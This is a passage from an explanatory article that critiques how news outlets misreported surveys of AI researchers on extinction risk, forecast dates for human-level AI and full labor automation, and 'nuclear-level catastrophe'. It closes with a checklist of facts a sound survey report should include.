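Some outlets reported the 5 percent threshold correctly. Scientific American wrote that half of the respondents "predicted a probability of 5 percent or more". The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* was also correct about the threshold, but it used "superintelligence" for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which doesn't have to be far beyond human ability. The article quoted Grace's view that a general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" is much more telling than the exact percentage.

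### Dates for tasks without dates for jobs

BroBible also quoted the 2047 date from the paper's abstract, by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task (HLMI). It left out the next sentence, which puts the 50% date for full automation of labor (FAOL) at 2116. The quote is accurate, but without the second date readers can't see how much the forecast depends on whether AI Impacts asked about tasks or jobs, and human-level machines seem closer.

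AI Impacts is partly responsible for coverage that gave only the earlier date. When it first published its 2022 results, it gave a date only for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) because it had not yet analyzed the answers about full automation of labor (FAOL). It warned that the HLMI date was probably earlier than an estimate based on the whole survey would be. Anyone who relied on that page could have repeated the warning but could not have quoted the FAOL date, which turned out to be 2164.

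### "36% of researchers fear nuclear-level catastrophe"

In April 2023 several outlets reported that a third of researchers feared or predicted an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. The figure came from the 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, in which 36% of those who took a side agreed, at least weakly, that it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause such a catastrophe this century.

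Electronic Specifier's *36% of researchers fear nuclear-level AI catastrophe*, based on material from the company Atlas VPN, contained the most serious error. It stated that more than a third of experts "believe that AI will cause" such a catastrophe, but respondents could call one plausible and still think it very unlikely. The article also misquoted the survey's statement, replacing "plausible" with "possible". It correctly gave the date of the survey and reported that the 36% included people who only weakly agreed.

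"Fear" is less wrong than "will", but the team didn't ask about fear. Improve the News' *Survey* summarized one side of the debate as arguing for a pause because a third of researchers "are warning" of a possible catastrophe, but the respondents had only ticked a box in an anonymous questionnaire.

Bove (2023) was more careful in his *Fortune* article, *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*. He kept the word "could" and mentioned that most respondents expected a positive overall effect. But he described them as researchers surveyed by Stanford, and in one place as "Stanford researchers". Futurism also credited the survey to Stanford. Stanford's annual AI Index had only reprinted the result, and the survey's organizers came mainly from New York University, the University of Washington and Johns Hopkins University. In a Fox News article, *Researchers predict artificial intelligence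 could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*, Koberg (2023) correctly explained that the Stanford report highlighted a study of the language-processing community. The headline, however, used the word "predict".

The mistaken credit to Stanford makes the survey seem larger and more recent than it was. The 36% represents at most 118 of the 327 people in the target group, and they answered before ChatGPT came out. Readers in April 2023 could easily have taken the figure as the field's reaction to ChatGPT.

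The phrase "nuclear-level catastrophe" in the headlines came from the survey team. Michael and colleagues gave each statement a short label, and they labeled this one "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe". The word "plausible" appeared only in the full statement below the label.

### The 3% from the London survey

Reports on the London survey understated concern. Karanam, a member of the survey team, published an article headlined "Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not". The headline was based on the finding that only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main worry.

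The same reasoning would support the headline "Are AI researchers concerned about misinformation? Our survey suggests not", because only 9% of respondents named misinformation. Yet 77% ticked it on the same survey's list of harms.

Karanam's article quotes the question as "What worries you most about AI?", but the questionnaire asked for "one thing". Without those words, readers can't tell that each person was supposed to name a single worry. The rest of the article is much better than its headline. It describes the 3% as people who were "most worried" about existential risk, gives the number of answers, prints the full table of worries and points out that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. An accurate headline would have been "Few AI researchers name extinction as their main worry".

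### What a sound report should contain

The press also reports individual opinions, which should not be confused with survey results. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm that followed when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios adds that Geoffrey Hinton has estimated the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. Reporters choose whom to quote, so these estimates can't show how common such views are. Hubinger's estimate also isn't directly comparable with the survey median of 5%, which has no time limit and includes disempowerment.

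The table lists the facts readers need to judge a survey result, using the general extinction question from 2023 as an example.

| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Who ran the survey, and when | AI Impacts, October 2023 |
| Whom they contacted | Recent authors at six AI publication venues |
| How many took part | 2,778, or 15% of those contacted |
| How many answered this question, and why not everyone | 1,321, because the software randomly assigned three versions |
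| What the question covered | "Future AI advances" causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment |
| Time limit and assumptions | None |
| The result, and what kind of number it is | Median probability 5%, mean 16.2% |
| How widely the answers varied | 47% of respondents gave at least 10% |
| Results for other wordings | Median of 10% for loss of control, 5% within 100 years |

A forecast date needs the same treatment, with the HLMI and FAOL dates side by side and the condition that science continues undisrupted.

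A short news item can give the most important facts in two sentences: "In a 2023 survey, half of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. About 15% of those contacted took part."
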